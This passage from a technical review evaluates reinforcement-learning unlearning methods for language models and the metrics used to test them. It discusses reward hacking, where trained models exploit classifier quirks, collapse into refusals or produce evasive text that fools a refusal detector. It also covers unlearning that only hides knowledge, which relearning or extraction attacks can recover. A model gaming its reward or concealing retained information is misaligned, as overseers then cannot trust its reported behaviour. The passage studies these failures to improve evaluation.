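| Retraining | Not reported | 0.381 | 0% |

The model ruined by gradient ascent is the best in the table by the objective that DareU optimises. Lu and colleagues don't report the most important number, the retrained model's average score. If it is below the ruined model's 0.013, the objective at least ranks the right model first. If it is, say, 0.1, the objective ranks gibberish above perfect unlearning, and zero is the wrong target for this classifier.

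Lu and colleagues present these scores as evidence that attribution correlates with recall, and so that a lower score means more unlearning. Across the nine models with a score, the correlation between the two averages is about 0.72, but this depends mostly on the extremes. Without the original, fine-tuned and gradient-ascent models, it falls to about 0.11, although six models are too few for a reliable estimate. SCRN lost most of its recall without any drop in its attribution score. IDK's answers are refusals that reveal almost nothing from the forget set, yet they score higher than DareU's.

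In another test, Lu and colleagues masked more and more words in the forget answers and found that the attribution score and recall fell together. They treat the masked answers as representing different levels of true unlearning. But deleting words from a reference answer necessarily lowers its recall and also removes the clues the classifier uses. The masked text is also a poor imitation of a retrained model's output, because a retrained model writes a fluent answer with different content.

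DareU produced far less gibberish than gradient ascent. Lu and colleagues suggest this may be due to the distillation term, which keeps the model close to the original on retain questions. If so, the low rate is weak evidence about the effect of the attribution objective. Gradient difference, which also trains on retain data but uses no attribution score, produced no gibberish.

In an example of DareU's gibberish from Lu and colleagues, the model lists supposed geology books with titles such as "Street KarAChi Karst Geology" and calls their author "Hinah AmeEN". Odd spelling and capitals can change a text classifier's score without changing what the answer is about, so training may have favoured them for that reason. They could also be ordinary damage from training, and one example isn't enough to tell which. A developer could check by correcting the spelling and scoring the answer again.

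### What the other checks can tell us

Lu and colleagues tested how much DareU depends on an accurate classifier by adding noise to it.

| Classifier accuracy | Forget recall | Retain recall | Tug-of-War |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.877 | 0.407 | 0.797 | 0.816 |
| 0.814 | 0.413 | 0.786 | 0.802 |
| 0.760 | 0.425 | 0.791 | 0.800 |
| 0.678 | 0.413 | 0.783 | 0.795 |
| 0.488 | 0.440 | 0.769 | 0.771 |

They conclude that DareU is robust to errors in attribution. This is plausible if the errors add random noise to the reward that is independent of the answers. The policy gradient multiplies each reward by ∇log π(y), which averages to zero over sampled answers, so independent noise adds nothing to the gradient on average. A classifier can then choose the wrong owner half the time and still provide a useful signal over many samples.

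Accurate attribution may instead contribute little to the result. Nearly halving the accuracy lowered the Tug-of-War score by only 0.045, while DareU's lead over gradient difference was 0.202. If the score kept falling linearly until accuracy reached zero, it would still be about 0.71. That extrapolation may well be wrong, because performance could drop sharply once the signal disappears, and the experiment stopped too early to show whether it does.

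Random noise is a mild test of reward hacking because the errors that matter most are systematic. For example, if a classifier always gives a low score to misspelled names, training can exploit that error repeatedly.

A more realistic systematic error occurs when the retain set contains the same facts as the forget set. The paraphrase experiment tests this case by including reworded forget examples in the retain set.

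| Model | Forget recall | Retain recall | Tug-of-War |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.768 | 0.880 | 0.745 |
| Retraining | 0.559 | 0.905 | 1.000 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.599 | 0.879 | 0.916 |
| DareU | 0.453 | 0.798 | 0.797 |

Lu and colleagues take DareU's score of 0.797 as evidence that overlap doesn't affect it. But the original model already scores 0.745, so DareU improves on it by only 0.052. Continuing to train on the retain set works much better. DareU should have lowered forget recall by 0.209 but lowered it by 0.315, about 50% too much. We would expect a score based on resemblance to cause this over-forgetting, because the retrained model can still give many of the answers using the paraphrases.

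To check for exploitation of one particular classifier, Lu and colleagues scored each trained model with all three attribution functions.

| Model | WASA watermark score | DeBERTaV3 classifier score | Language-model classifier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.854 | 0.820 | 0.738 |
| Trained on WASA | 0.772 | 0.481 | 0.376 |
| Trained on DeBERTaV3 classifier | 0.702 | 0.450 | 0.396 |
| Trained on language-model classifier | 0.703 | 0.423 | 0.324 |

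Every reward lowered all three scores, which Lu and colleagues regard as evidence of genuine unlearning. This result makes it less likely that the model only exploited a single classifier's quirks. Training on the language-model classifier's score cut that score by 56% and the DeBERTaV3 score by 48%. But both classifiers learned from the same texts and owner labels, so they may share weaknesses.

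The watermark score fell by only 18%, possibly because the text changed more than the model's underlying association with the withdrawn owner. However, training directly on the watermark reward lowered this score even less, so it may be harder to reduce. The retrained model's scores would also show how far each score ought to fall. Without them, the table shows only that the scores moved together.

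### Four rewards, four kinds of behaviour

Lu and colleagues mostly used rewards that measure the same thing. Balbastre, Orduña and Pérez (2026) compared rewards based on different definitions of success in *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability*. They tried to make Qwen2.5 models forget ten well-known people, including Bruce Lee, Karl Marx and Serena Williams, using prompts from RWKU, a benchmark for unlearning real-world knowledge.

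The models learned about these people in pretraining, so there is no retrained model for comparison. Balbastre and colleagues instead specify the behaviour they want. If someone asks which martial art Bruce Lee created, the model should say something useful about martial arts in general without revealing anything specific to him. This differs from the usual standard for unlearning, since a retrained model might guess or get the answer wrong, but it gives a clear goal for judging the rewards.

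They used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) with eight sampled answers to each question. The advantage of answer i, with reward r_i, is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards + 0.0001).

The rewards were as follows.

- The lexical reward is 1 if an answer contains no phrase from a list of forbidden ones, and 0 otherwise.
- The anti-refusal reward is 0.4F + 0.6NF, where F is the lexical reward and N is the probability, according to a refusal detector, that the answer isn't a refusal.
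- The rubric reward is 0 if the detector finds a refusal. Otherwise a language model judges the answer. Leaking information about the person earns 0, an answer centred on the person earns 0.1, other flaws earn 0 to 0.6, and a useful answer about the broader topic earns 1.
- The refusal reward is the detector's probability that the answer is a refusal. Balbastre and colleagues included it as a contrast, because refusal isn't the behaviour they want.

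They trained models of four sizes on each reward, both from the original weights and after a warm-up of ordinary training on examples of broad-topic answers. The 320 runs took about 89 GPU-hours. A language model other than the one used in the rubric reward then audited the trained models' answers to 60 held-out questions about each person. The table gives the median share of answers with each label for models that had the warm-up.

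| Model size | Reward | Useful on the broader topic | Reveals specific information | Refuses or avoids the topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | Lexical | 0.058 | 0.025 | 0.983 |
| 0.5 billion | Anti-refusal | 0.908 | 0.575 | 0.200 |
| 0.5 billion | Rubric | 0.983 | 0.008 | 0.708 |
| 0.5 billion | Refusal | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| 1.5 billion | Lexical | 0.017 | 0.008 | 0.992 |
| 1.5 billion | Anti-refusal | 0.975 | 0.308 | 0.375 |
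| 1.5 billion | Rubric | 0.992 | 0.033 | 0.608 |
| 1.5 billion | Refusal | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| 3 billion | Lexical | 0.600 | 0.325 | 0.733 |
| 3 billion | Anti-refusal | 0.950 | 0.450 | 0.325 |
| 3 billion | Rubric | 0.983 | 0.017 | 0.825 |
| 3 billion | Refusal | 0.067 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| 7 billion | Lexical | 0.958 | 0.500 | 0.183 |
| 7 billion | Anti-refusal | 0.975 | 0.367 | 0.458 |
| 7 billion | Rubric | 0.983 | 0.017 | 0.775 |
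| 7 billion | Refusal | 0.092 | 0.067 | 0.950 |

An answer can have more than one label. For example, an answer that discusses martial arts in general can be useful on the broader topic and also avoid the question about Bruce Lee. This is why the rubric reward has high figures in the last column.

The lexical reward made the two smaller models refuse or avoid almost every question, which Balbastre and colleagues call refusal collapse. A refusal or evasion contains no forbidden phrase, so it earns the full reward. The larger models wrote more useful text under the same reward but also revealed more about the person.

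Penalising refusals led to a different kind of evasion. When asked how the Industrial Revolution influenced Karl Marx, a model trained without the warm-up produced an apology and a description of its obligations as an AI under laws and guidelines instead of an answer. The refusal detector classified this text as a non-refusal. Such evasion was common in the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained without the warm-up, whose median rate of refusal or avoidance was 100%.

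The refusal reward allowed the opposite error. Asked a long question about Marlon Brando's acting technique, a seven-billion-parameter model replied only "This method is transformative." The detector classified this as a refusal, although the model neither declined to answer nor said that it didn't know.

The rubric reward was the only one that consistently produced useful text with little leakage, but one answer to a question about Bruce Lee earned the full reward although it was vague, made questionable claims about films and broke off in the middle. The comparison also favours this reward, because the warm-up taught the models the style of answer that the rubric rewards, and the rubric score determined when the warm-up stopped. Balbastre and colleagues accept that the result doesn't show the rubric would be best from a neutral starting point.

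### Good rewards that cannot start, and benchmarks that miss the result

The warm-up was necessary because GRPO can learn only from differences between sampled answers. If all eight answers name Bruce Lee's martial art, they get the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. Without the warm-up, the smallest model got a learning signal from the rubric reward for only five of the ten people, the next model for two, the three-billion-parameter model for one and the largest for none. Sampling 16 or 32 answers instead of eight didn't solve the problem for the lexical reward in trial runs with the two larger models.

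Only one three-billion-parameter run without a warm-up counted as learning from the rubric, and 98% of its audited answers still revealed specific information.

DareU could face a similar difficulty, because the original model has memorised its TOFU answers and will often reproduce them when sampled. DareU uses a value function instead of comparing a group of answers, so it can still get a signal from differences between questions. But this signal doesn't supply a good alternative answer if the model never writes one.

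RWKU benchmark scores were a poor guide to leakage. For the three-billion-parameter model after the warm-up, the anti-refusal reward lowered the median forget score by 0.217 and the rubric reward lowered it by 0.218, but their leakage rates in the audit were 45% and 1.7%. A developer who looked only at the benchmark would have chosen the lexical reward, which lowered the score most, by 0.316, although the model trained with it leaked specific information in 32.5% of answers.

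Each combination of person, reward, model size and starting point had only one training run, so the spread reflects differences between people as well as random variation in training. The audit also relied on a language model's judgement and looked only at each trained model's most likely answer to each question. But the difference between 45% and 1.7% is too large for these limits to explain easily, and the Marx and Brando examples don't depend on statistics.

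### Faster optimisation of the same proxy

A different line of research tries to make the reward more informative. Zaradoukas, Gabrielli and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, compared three rewards based on lists of forbidden phrases, using Phi-3-Mini, a language model with 3.8 billion weights, and 20 people from RWKU. The binary reward is the same kind of all-or-nothing test as the lexical reward above. The exponential reward counts the matches m and returns

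exp(−m/τ).

With τ = 0.5, the setting that worked best, one match gives a reward of 0.135 and two give 0.018. The third reward uses PageRank, a method for ranking items by their links, to find the phrases most closely related to the person. The reward is 1 minus the total weight of the phrases that appear, with a minimum of 0. Two central phrases with a weight of 0.9 each give a reward of 0, while two minor ones with a weight of 0.1 each give 0.8.

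These graded rewards can differ between answers that all contain forbidden phrases, so GRPO gets a signal where the binary reward would give none. The table shows recall on forget questions after 1,500 steps (lower is better).

| Reward | Fill in the blank | Question and answer | Adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.657 | 0.539 | 0.629 |
| Binary | 0.372 | 0.365 | 0.408 |
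| Exponential | 0.379 | 0.382 | 0.417 |
| PageRank | 0.346 | 0.350 | 0.390 |

The PageRank reward took 500 steps to reach the average improvement that the binary reward reached in 1,500. The exponential reward finished slightly worse than the binary reward on all three tests, although Zaradoukas and colleagues summarise both graded rewards as consistently better. PageRank's final advantage is small compared with the variation between people.

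The claim that general abilities stayed stable needs some care. Scores on four of the five tests changed little, but the fluency score rose from 33.8 to about 132 under every reward. Two membership-inference scores also grew by almost the same factor, about 3.9, which suggests that the original and trained models were scored on different scales. If so, we can't tell from the fluency figures whether the writing got better or worse.

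All three rewards count exact matches, so a paraphrase or a misspelled name can earn the full reward. A more detailed reward doesn't fix this and may help the model learn to exploit it sooner. The same applies to DareU's scores for parts of an answer, which give more frequent feedback during training but still measure the same resemblance.

### What the usual remedies can and cannot prevent

One common remedy is to penalise the model for moving away from its starting point. This can prevent sudden collapse, but a KL penalty measures only how far the model has moved, not whether it moved in the right direction. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty raised the proxy score at a given distance but did not measurably improve the gold score. Balbastre and colleagues used a KL penalty in all their runs and still saw both refusal collapse and exploitation of the detector.

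The penalty is especially hard to use in unlearning because the retrained model's answers on the forget set are far from the original model's. Strengthening the penalty reduces exploitation of the classifier but also keeps information that should be removed. DareU also updates its reference policy after each pass through the data, so in longer runs the penalty limits how far the model moves within a pass but not its total distance from the original model.

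Distillation on the retain set is more targeted, since it protects answers that should stay the same. But it doesn't constrain answers to questions in the forget set, where a misspelled name or an evasive reply would appear. It also didn't prevent over-forgetting in the paraphrase experiment, even though the paraphrases were in the retain set. It protects knowledge outside both sets only indirectly, if at all.

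Early stopping avoids the later part of the curve if the developer knows where the peak is, but the attribution score can't be used to find it. DareU's main run came close to the retrained model's recall with an average score of 0.324, so waiting for the score to reach zero would probably mean stopping too late. A developer could withhold a few owners' data from the original fine-tuning and measure recall on questions about it. This would give a rough idea of how a model answers questions about data it wasn't trained on, but not the right target for each forget example, which depends on how much of it can be inferred from the retain set.

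A held-out classifier can reveal when a model has learned to exploit the one used in training. It works best when it differs in data and task as well as architecture. A second owner classifier trained on the same texts would probably also give a high score to a fact that the model could have learned from the retain set. The audit by Balbastre and colleagues caught more because it tested different things, including whether the answer was useful. But once a developer uses a held-out score to choose settings or decide when to stop, that score becomes another proxy being optimised.

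A developer can also correct the proxy itself. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* includes a proof that its repaired rewards aren't hackable under the definition in *Correlated Proxies*, so optimising them doesn't leave the policy worse than the reference policy. For unlearning, with the original model as the reference, this would guarantee a result no worse than doing nothing. The developer would still need feedback about influence, which people can't reliably judge by reading an answer.

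### The missing control

None of these experiments shows how much of DareU's success comes from attribution. Balbastre and colleagues cite earlier research in which GRPO strengthened behaviour that a model already had, even when the reward was spurious. Something similar could happen in DareU. The original model's answers on the forget set are almost perfect copies of the reference answers, so nearly any change to them lowers recall, while the distillation term protects the retain set. Together these might produce a good Tug-of-War score even if the reward were uninformative.

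To test this, Lu and colleagues could shuffle the owner labels across the training texts, train the same classifier on them, and run DareU with the same number of updates and distillation term. For each forget question, the reward would penalise resemblance to the randomly assigned owner. If the classifier memorised the shuffled labels, the original answers would still receive high scores, but the scores would no longer reflect what an owner's texts have in common. A result close to 0.816 would suggest that moving away from memorised text is enough and that identifying the owner adds little.

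A stricter version would keep the real classifier but shuffle its scores among the answers in each batch. The rewards would have the same distribution but no connection to the text. If forget recall still fell to about 0.4, the updates themselves would be responsible for much of the apparent unlearning. If it stayed near 0.9, the classifier's information would be necessary, although the experiment wouldn't show whether that information concerns influence or only resemblance. An unlearning run on TOFU takes about eight minutes, so three runs of each version would take less than an hour, plus the time to train the shuffled classifier.

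## How can one tell whether the influence is gone or only hidden?

Scoring a model's answers measures only what it writes in response to the questions tested. Its weights may still contain a fact that no longer appears in its answers.

Suppose a model answers question i about an author with strength g · m_i, where m_i stores fact i and g is a switch shared by all the facts about that author. The original model has g = 1 and m_i = 1 for all 20 facts. A model retrained without those facts has g = 1 and m_i = 0. An unlearning method might instead set g to 0 and leave every m_i at 1. The unlearned and retrained models then both answer all 20 questions with strength 0, so one can't distinguish them by their answers.

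Further training can show whether the influence is gone or only hidden. In the unlearned model, one gradient step of size 1 on the first fact, with the loss ½(g·m₁ − 1)², changes only g, which returns to 1, so all 20 facts come back. In the retrained model, the same step changes only m₁, so the model learns the first fact and none of the others.

Unlearning seems to sometimes hide knowledge in real networks without removing it. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning in language models, describes research in which fine-tuning-based unlearning mostly changed coefficients in the output layer and didn't remove the stored knowledge. Inspecting the weights can't settle whether the influence is gone, since Thudi and colleagues showed that training with or without given data can produce the same weights. In practice, information is hidden if it is easier to recover from the unlearned model than from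 one retrained without the data.

### Does the model still recognise the text?

Membership inference uses the probabilities that a model gives to the original text, so it can detect traces that don't appear in the answers. Lu and colleagues used the Min-K% test, which Shi and colleagues introduced in 2024. For a text x, let E be the K% of tokens to which the model gives the lowest probabilities. The score is

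Min-K%(x) = (1/|E|) · Σ log π(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}), summed over the tokens t in E.

An unfamiliar text usually contains a few tokens, such as names and numbers, to which the model assigns low probability, and training on the text raises those probabilities. Suppose the model gives five tokens the probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02. With K = 40, the value in DareU's tests, the score is the average log probability of the two least likely tokens, about −3.1. After training, the probabilities might be 0.95, 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, which raises the score to −0.29.

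A tester could label every text that scores above some threshold a training text. Plotting the share of forget texts labelled correctly against the share of held-out texts labelled wrongly, for every threshold, gives a curve, and the area under it (AUC) summarises the test. The AUC is the probability that a random forget text scores higher than a random held-out text, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

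The test distinguishes the original model from the retrained one on the arXiv abstracts, but it is uninformative on TOFU because even the retrained model has an AUC of 0.997 there.

| Model | AUC with Llama2 | AUC with Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.911 | 1.0000 |
| Retraining | 0.580 | 0.681 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.898 | 1.0000 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.652 | 0.782 |
| Gradient difference | 0.818 | 0.864 |
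| SCRUB | 0.026 | 0.025 |
| SCRN | 0.580 | 0.997 |
| NPO | 0.777 | 0.997 |
| DareU | 0.880 | 0.9998 |

With Llama2, DareU moved only 9% of the way from the original model to the retrained one, and with Qwen3 it hardly moved. This is probably the clearest sign that DareU changed the model's answers more than its familiarity with the removed text. The method's design is consistent with this, since it scores the answers the model writes and never uses the probability of the original abstract. Lu and colleagues discuss the test's failure on TOFU but not these results.

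However, the AUC depends only on the ranking of the texts. The probability of every forget abstract could fall a long way without changing the AUC, as long as the held-out abstracts still scored lower. The Qwen3 result therefore means that someone with access to the model's probabilities could still pick out the forget texts almost perfectly, although the probabilities themselves may have changed.

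A very low AUC isn't a success either. SCRUB's AUC of 0.026 means forget texts nearly always score below held-out ones, so reversing the test would identify the forget texts with an AUC of 0.974. SCRN matched the retrained model almost exactly with Llama2, but its recall on the retain set was only 0.191.

The retrained models score above 0.5 partly because texts from different categories differ. For Qwen3, earlier exposure to the abstracts may also contribute. *WaterDrum* (Lu, Niu et al., 2025), the source of the abstracts, explains that the papers appeared after Llama2's release, so Llama2's pretraining data shouldn't include them. Qwen3 is newer, and its pretraining data may include some.

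### Changing the question or the answer

A model might avoid an answer only when the question is worded exactly as in training. To check for this, Lu and colleagues paraphrased the TOFU forget questions.

| Model | Forget recall, original questions | Forget recall, paraphrased questions | Tug-of-War, paraphrased questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.908 | 0.522 | 0.792 |
| Retraining | 0.381 | 0.348 | 1.000 |
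| Fine-tuning | 0.772 | 0.466 | 0.834 |
| DareU | 0.407 | 0.321 | 0.837 |

Paraphrasing the questions didn't bring the answers back, and DareU ended up slightly below the retrained model. This is evidence against the simplest kind of hiding, but the test is weak. Paraphrasing alone shrank the original model's lead over the retrained one from 0.527 to 0.174. As a result, a model with nothing removed gets a combined score of 0.792, and plain fine-tuning, which barely unlearned the original answers, does about as well as DareU. Recall alone separates the two methods, but DareU's loss on the retain set cancels its advantage in the combined score.

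Paraphrasing can reveal much more in other experiments. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) cites one by Doshi and Stickland in which paraphrased inputs raised the scores of supposedly unlearned models as much as tenfold.

The model can also reword its answer. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) calls it "spurious unlearning" when a metric falls almost to zero while the model still reveals the sensitive information in different words. ROUGE-L recall is vulnerable to this because it counts matching words. The paper recommends using a language model as a judge, which can compare meanings but still evaluates only the answers.

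Extraction strength tests literal memory instead. If a text has T tokens and the model needs the first k of them to reproduce the rest exactly, then

extraction strength = 1 − k/T.

The original Llama2 model averaged 0.101 on the forget abstracts, which means it typically needed about 90% of an abstract before it could complete the rest word for word. After DareU, it needed nearly 99%. The next table shows, for each test, how much of the gap between the original and retrained models DareU closed on the arXiv forget set.

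| Test | Llama2 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 87% | 65% |
| ROUGE-L recall | 57% | 61% |
| Membership AUC | 9% | Less than 1% |

These results are compatible. Changing one word is enough to break an exact continuation, so extraction strength can fall quickly, whereas the membership AUC moves only when the forget texts become about as unlikely as texts the model has never seen. Reporting only the first test would therefore make the unlearning look much more successful than reporting only the last.

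### Scores that a broken model can win

TOFU's truth ratio compares wrong answers with a correct one:

truth ratio = average of P(wrong answer | q)^(1/length) / P(correct answer | q)^(1/length).

The exponents correct for differences in answer length. A model that has learned the fact gives the correct answer a much higher probability than wrong ones, so its ratio is low. This gap tends to be smaller in a model that never learned the fact, which puts its ratio closer to 1.

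A broken model can also get a ratio close to 1, because it assigns a low probability to every sensible sentence. If the length-adjusted probabilities are 0.0008 for the wrong answers and 0.0010 for the correct one, the ratio is 0.8. A working model with probabilities of 0.40 and 0.50 gets the same ratio. This explains how the gradient-ascent model could score higher than the retrained one on TOFU (0.739 to 0.669). SCRN scored highest, with 0.774, although its retain recall was only 0.270.

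The ratio is more useful for models that still work. With Qwen3, DareU raised it from 0.378 to 0.406, only 18% of the way to the retrained model's 0.537. DareU covered 62% of the distance in the run that updated all of Llama2's weights. The method may remove more influence when it isn't limited to adapters, but one run isn't enough to be sure.

### Teaching the model again

Relearning tests apply the idea behind the switch example. The tester fine-tunes the unlearned model and measures how quickly the missing knowledge returns.

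Lu and colleagues fine-tuned their unlearned Llama2 models on the TOFU forget set and plotted the gain in recall. The DareU model regained the answers more slowly than the models unlearned with gradient ascent, NPO and IDK. Lu and colleagues interpret this as resistance to relearning, but the DareU model still regained the answers faster than the retrained model.

The favourable half of this comparison is less convincing because the plot measures each model's gain from its own starting recall. Gradient ascent started at 0.000, IDK at 0.028 and DareU at 0.407. If all three returned to the original model's 0.908, they would gain 0.908, 0.880 and 0.501, so DareU has less recall to regain. The retrained model is the fairest comparison because it started at 0.381, close to DareU. DareU recovered faster than the retrained model, which suggests that some of the information was still in its weights.

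Fine-tuning on the whole forget set would teach any model the answers, leaving only the speed of recovery informative, so it is better to train on a small part. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) fine-tuned unlearned models on a random tenth of the forget set. The retrained model's extraction strength stayed low throughout. Among the unlearned models, optimiser updates that treated each weight matrix as a whole led to less recovery than updates that treated every weight separately. Models unlearned with the NPO objective ended with the lowest extraction strength with both kinds of update.

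*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) fine-tunes unlearned models on harmless data that doesn't overlap with the target texts. The models still tended to recover the target content, which the paper attributes to syntax. The new data can't have taught the models the missing answers, so this is stronger evidence of hidden information than recovery after training on the answers themselves.

How closely fine-tuning data must be related to the forgotten data to restore the knowledge probably depends on the unlearning method. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) examines methods that remove hazardous knowledge by disturbing a model's internal activations. Fine-tuning on a few samples from the forget set, or on related ones, restored the knowledge completely, while fine-tuning on unrelated samples did not. Attacks aimed at recovering knowledge of biology also restored some knowledge of cybersecurity, as one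 would expect if unlearning had turned off something the two subjects share.

Different recovery methods can lead to opposite conclusions about whether a model still holds the knowledge. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), gradient ascent lowered the forget-set score of the language model Yi-6B from 78.90 to 0. Special prompts, jailbreaks, examples in the prompt and lower numerical precision all failed to recover the knowledge. Relearning then brought the score back to 78.21, and a measure of how far the model's internal representations had moved fell from 31.66 to 1.04.

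Slow recovery under a relearning attack suggests that the influence is gone, but only if the model had lost the target knowledge before the attack and still works otherwise. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) describes such an attack on 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. Two models that had stayed otherwise intact regained 27 and 30 percentage points of accuracy on hazardous topics. Badly damaged models regained little because they could no longer answer questions in general. Models that unlearning had hardly changed also regained little, because they had lost little.

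Some attacks are too powerful to test whether a model still contains information. A soft-token attack searches for numerical inputs, not limited to real words, that make a model produce a chosen answer. *SoK* describes a finding that such attacks can't reliably audit unlearning because they behave like an extreme form of prompt tuning. If the search has enough freedom, it can supply the information itself, so a tester could extract a fact that the model never learned.

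### Checking for an owner's watermark

An attribution method that the developer didn't use during unlearning avoids some of these problems. WaterDrum, the metric proposed by Lu, Niu and colleagues, uses a watermark that the data owner adds before training.

1. The owner chooses a secret key and has a language model paraphrase each text. At every token, the key and the preceding tokens determine an ordering of the vocabulary, which slightly shifts the choice of word.
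2. The developer trains on the paraphrases, and the model picks up the same slight preferences.
3. After unlearning, the owner asks the model about the texts and uses the key to measure how strongly the pattern appears in its answers.

The expected score is zero for text without the watermark, so the owner doesn't need a retrained model to know the target. The owner needs only the model's answers, not its probabilities or weights. If the developer never learns the key, it can't train the model against this score.

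Unlike a text classifier, the watermark can distinguish two owners who supplied the same fact, because their keys produce different wording. Lu, Niu and colleagues tested this by adding copies or paraphrases of the TOFU forget set to the retain set. They then measured each metric's AUC for separating retain from forget questions on the retrained model.

| Forget data also in the retain set | ROUGE-L recall | Truth ratio | WaterDrum |
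|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | 0.510 | 0.508 | 0.926 |
| Paraphrases | 0.798 | 0.472 | 0.954 |
| None | 0.908 | 0.747 | 0.928 |

The comparison favours WaterDrum somewhat, since only its model was trained on watermarked texts. When ROUGE-L was computed on a model trained on the same watermarked texts, its result for exact copies rose from 0.510 to 0.926. Watermarking had made the owners' copies differ in wording, which even a simple word comparison could detect.

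WaterDrum's more distinctive advantage is that its score should be zero when no influence remains, so it doesn't need a retrained model as a baseline. Lu, Niu and colleagues tested this by training models on the retain set plus varying shares of the forget set and checking whether the score rose in proportion to the share. On the arXiv abstracts without duplicates, a line through zero had an R² of 0.963 for WaterDrum and 0.650 for ROUGE-L, where 1 is a perfect fit. When they subtracted the retrained model's ROUGE-L value from each score, the R² for ROUGE-L rose to 0.998. Ordinary recall, as measured by ROUGE-L, is thus a good measure of partial unlearning when a retrained model is available, and WaterDrum is most useful when one isn't.

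Like WASA, the method can't help with models that already exist. Short answers also carry little signal, so an owner would have to combine many of them. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the test detected half of the watermarked outputs when they were 13 tokens long and 90% when they were 59 tokens long.

More fundamentally, WaterDrum measures only what appears in the output. The model with its switch at 0 would pass, as would a model that wrote gibberish. A verifier could combine the watermark with a relearning test, fine-tuning the unlearned model on unmarked paraphrases of the forget texts and checking whether the owner's watermark returns. If it did, it would have to come from the weights, because the new data doesn't contain it.

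Lu and colleagues, four of whom also worked on WaterDrum, cite it in support of de-attribution but don't report a WaterDrum score for DareU. Such a score, computed with a key not used in training, would be a more independent check than another owner classifier.

### Could gradient-based influence serve as a test?

An influence score of zero doesn't show that a text's influence is gone, because memorising a text also brings its gradient close to zero. A tester could check whether the gradients of the forget texts are now as large as those of unseen texts, but this would be another membership test and would need a similar comparison set.

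Influence between two forget texts may be more useful. The dot product of their gradients estimates how much a small training step on one would lower the loss on the other. In the example with the switch, the gradients of any two facts point along g in the unlearned model, so their dot product is 1. In the retrained model they point along m₁ and m₂, and the dot product is 0. This calculation predicts the result of the relearning test without any training.

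In a real model, two texts by the same owner would have partly similar gradients because they have similar topics and style, so the verifier would have to compare the result with pairs of texts the model never saw. The estimate also covers only the first small step. Neither the DareU experiments nor the *OpenUnlearning* comparison tested influence this way, so the method remains a suggestion.

### How reliable are the tests themselves?

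Dorna and colleagues evaluated 12 unlearning metrics using a small Llama model and the TOFU benchmark. They trained 30 models on data that included the forget set's information and 30 on data that didn't, and measured how well each metric separated the two groups. They then took about 400 unlearned models, excluded those that had lost more than a fifth of their general usefulness, and checked whether favourable scores on each metric stayed favourable after two kinds of intervention.

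One was quantisation, which rounds each weight to one of 16 values to save memory. Rounding adds no information about the forget set, but it can undo unlearning that changed the weights only slightly. The other was relearning, for which they calculated

relearning score = (retrained model's gain) / (unlearned model's gain), with a maximum of 1.

If the metric rises by 0.1 for the retrained model and by 0.25 for the unlearned one, the score is 0.4. The table gives some of their results, where higher is better.

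| Metric | Separates models with and without the data | Quantisation | Relearning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Min-K% | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.67 |

Extraction strength was the most reliable metric overall. ROUGE, the basis of DareU's main results, was among the worst at telling the two groups of models apart. The truth ratio was the best at this, but all 60 models in the test came from ordinary training, so the test didn't include the kind of damage that gave a ruined model a high score on it.

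Min-K% also did well on TOFU here, although it was useless in the DareU experiments. Dorna and colleagues note that privacy metrics need held-out texts from the same distribution as the forget set, and Lu and colleagues suspect that their held-out texts came from a different one. Min-K% may therefore work on TOFU with better-matched held-out texts.

A metric can get a low robustness score because of the unlearning method rather than a flaw in the metric. If a method only hides knowledge, any accurate measure of that knowledge will rise when the knowledge comes back. The scores depend on both the metrics and the eight unlearning methods that produced the models, so they could change as methods improve.

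Later comparisons rank the metrics differently. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), which tests 13 metrics on a model that handles both images and text, ranks BLEU, another measure of word overlap, first and ROUGE-L second. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) extends the method of Dorna and colleagues to 20 metrics, and its new score ranks first both for separating the models and for robustness. The score uses activation patching, which inserts internal activations from one run of a model into another to find out what information they carry. It is promising for finding knowledge that answers don't reveal, but other researchers should confirm the result, and an outsider without access to the weights couldn't use the score.

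An evaluation that combines several metrics still needs a target. In Dorna and colleagues' tests, the retrained model scored 0.31 and gradient difference scored 0.97 on a scale where higher means less memorised knowledge. Gradient difference removed far more than it should have, and its privacy score was only 0.003, compared with 1.00 for the retrained model. The ranking of the methods also depended on how the researchers combined the scores.

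### Working without a retrained model

A data owner who can only ask the model questions has few ways to check whether the influence is gone. Paraphrased questions, with a judge that compares the meanings of answers, can reveal information that is still easy to reach. A watermark can show whether the model retains the owner's wording, if the owner added it before the model was trained. Neither method can rule out that fine-tuning would bring the information back.

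The developer can do more, especially with some preparation. Yao and colleagues proposed estimating how a retrained model would perform by using a substitute set from the same distribution as the forget set. If the developer has withheld a few owners' data as a guide for early stopping, that data could serve as the substitute set. The developer could then fine-tune one copy of the unlearned model on a tenth of the forget set and another on a tenth of the substitute set, and compare how much each improves on the remaining nine-tenths of its set. Greater improvement on the forget set would suggest that the model still contains hidden information about it.

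The comparison is unreliable if the retain set shares facts with the forget set, because even a perfectly unlearned model could then learn the forget texts faster. Lu, Niu and colleagues make a similar objection to substitute sets and to scores based on how random or uncertain a model's predictions are, because these methods often don't account for what a model can infer from pretraining and the retain set. A score that rewards randomness could also favour a broken model.

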